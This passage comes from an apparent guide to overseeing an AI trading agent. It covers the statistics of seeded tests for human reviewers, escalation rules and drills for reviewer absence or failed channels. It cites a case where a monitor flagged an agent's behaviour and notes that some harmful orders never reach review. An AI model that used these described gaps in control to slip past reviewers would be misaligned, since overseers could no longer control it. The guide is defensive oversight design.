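upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)     (roughly 3/n)
```

Here n is the number of tests. When the reviewer misses some of them, the margin of error around the catch rate is approximately:

```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

p is the share the reviewer caught. A reviewer who catches 36 of 60 has a measured catch rate of 60%, plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%.

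| Number of tests | Highest plausible miss rate if the reviewer misses none | Margin around a catch rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | ± 21 points |
| 60 | 5% | ± 12 points |
| 100 | 3% | ± 10 points |
| 240 | 1.2% | ± 6 points |

Sixty tests are enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, but not to rank two careful ones. If Ana catches 36 and Ben catches 30, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one person's catch rate from 60% to 45%, the desk would need about 170 tests before the fall and 170 after it, which would take more than a year at one a day.

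Airports need many tests too. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 took 93 fake images per screener. They consider that enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a screener gets k times as many images:

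```
new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

If the scores' reliability, r, is 0.7, using four times as many images raises it to about 0.9. By the last half-year, most screeners were finding nearly all the fakes, so their scores differed less, and it took 189 images to reach an r of 0.7. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. A trading desk with three reviewers shouldn't punish anyone based on 60 tests.

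The choice of tests can change the score more than the reviewer does. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 8% of cases of one silent defect and 75% of another. If a desk tested reviewers with equal numbers of two such faults, then switched to three easy ones for every hard one, the catch rate would rise from about 42% to 58% with no change in the reviewers. The mix should therefore stay the same each quarter, even as new examples replace old ones.

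### Testing the whole system

Unlike fake images, which test only the person at the screen, covert tests also check the equipment and procedures, and their results can be much worse. Kerley and Cook (2017) reported in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed in more than half of a series of undercover tests. Their source called a failure rate of 80% "in the ballpark".

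The same difference applies to trading. Of the 0.64 harmful orders that get through at the example desk each day, 0.4 never reach the reviewer, so a seeded test at the gate can't reveal them. The desk should also start some tests earlier, by giving a copy of the agent a false news story or a wrong holding in the paper account and following what happens. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* similarly proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted faults that get past both the automated monitors and the people.

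Tests are useful only if someone acts on the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US government's auditors, found that covert testers had submitted nine weaknesses in airport security for correction since 2015. By September 2018 the responsible agency had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months just to decide which office should start work on a fix. The problem seems to persist, since CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had not given the required response to a watchdog's report from November 2025. At a trading desk, each test that reviewers fail should have a named owner and a deadline, and the owner should repeat the test after the fix.

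### When to loosen or tighten the agent's freedom

Tightening oversight should be quick and automatic, while loosening it should need a person's decision. AllPath follows this pattern. If the account falls too far from its peak, rule changes need approval again until a person resets the system. The agent also can't propose changes to its own level of authority. The account never fell far enough to trigger the return to approvals, so the effect of that rule in practice is unknown.

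The example desk might use these rules:

| What happens | What changes |
|---|---|
| The account falls 5% from its peak | Every purchase waits for approval until a person resets the system |
| A reviewer catches fewer than 30 of 60 tests | The desk halves the agent's size limits and retrains the reviewer |
| More than 10% of requests expire in a week | The agent may propose fewer purchases until the desk adds a reviewer |
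| A stop-loss is missing at the broker | The agent makes no purchases until a person restores it |
| The desk changes the agent's model or instructions | The agent returns to paper trading, and its first live orders all wait |

The fall in the account is a good reason for someone to look into it, but it doesn't show that the agent traded badly, since the whole market may have fallen. Sales that reduce risk stay exempt from the extra approval. If the desk checks the second rule once every 60 tests, a reviewer who really catches 60% of bad orders will fail it about 4% of the time. One who catches 45% will fail about 75% of the time, and one who catches 30% will almost always fail.

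If the catch rate is low, the safer response is to reduce what the agent can do until the review improves or a tested control replaces it. Dropping approval without another safeguard would give the agent more freedom just when the desk has learned that one of its protections is weak. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds what people can handle.

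Before loosening a rule, the desk has to recheck past orders. Suppose ten of the 20 orders held each day are additions to large, familiar holdings, and the desk wants to let them go out with a notice instead of an approval. A second person rechecks 300 of them, which is 30 trading days' worth, and finds none that were harmful. The true share of harmful orders could still be 1%, or 0.1 a day. A reviewer would have stopped 0.06 of those, saving $60 a day if each miss costs $1,000. Removing the approval saves ten minutes of one reviewer's time and about $10 in false rejections each day. So finding no harmful orders among 300 may not justify the change unless the orders are also small enough that a miss would cost much less.

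If the desk loosens a rule, it should do so for one kind of order at a time and keep rechecking a sample. When the model changes, the count should start again.

### A drill for absent reviewers and a failed channel

Seeded tests only measure what people do when a request reaches them, so the desk can also run a drill to test what happens when a request doesn't get through. The drill can use the paper account and a copy of the gate, but with the reviewers' real phones.

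| What the desk breaks | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody answers a request to buy | The request expires as a rejection, and the agent gets the reason and doesn't keep resubmitting it |
| Nobody answers a request for an urgent sale | The deputy gets a call, and after ten minutes the exit plan approved earlier takes over |
| The chat service stops delivering messages | The gate notices and calls or texts the reviewers, who log in to the dashboard |
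| The broker connection drops just after an order goes out | The gate marks the order as uncertain and alerts a person instead of sending it again |
| Someone removes a stop-loss | The daily comparison with the broker's list finds it |
| Someone presses the stop switch | New orders stop first, then the open ones disappear from the broker's list |

AllPath had a similar broker failure by accident when a program it needed for trading options went missing. For two and a half hours it couldn't close some option positions, although it had already sold the related shares. The software logged 18 failed attempts before the orders went through. Zhang's remedy is to check that such programs are available before relying on them, and to give an outage its own alert so that it doesn't look like an ordinary rejected order.

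The desk should time each drill until the danger has ended, not just until someone responds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. An agent that trades once a minute could place 150 orders in that time. The drill will show whether a reviewer who sees the problem has to find a manager before pressing the stop switch.

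Drills at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with everyone at their desks, will make the system look better than it is. AllPath's longest wait for a decision, 80.7 hours, included a weekend, so at least one drill a year should start late on a Friday, with one reviewer on vacation and the deputy's phone switched off.
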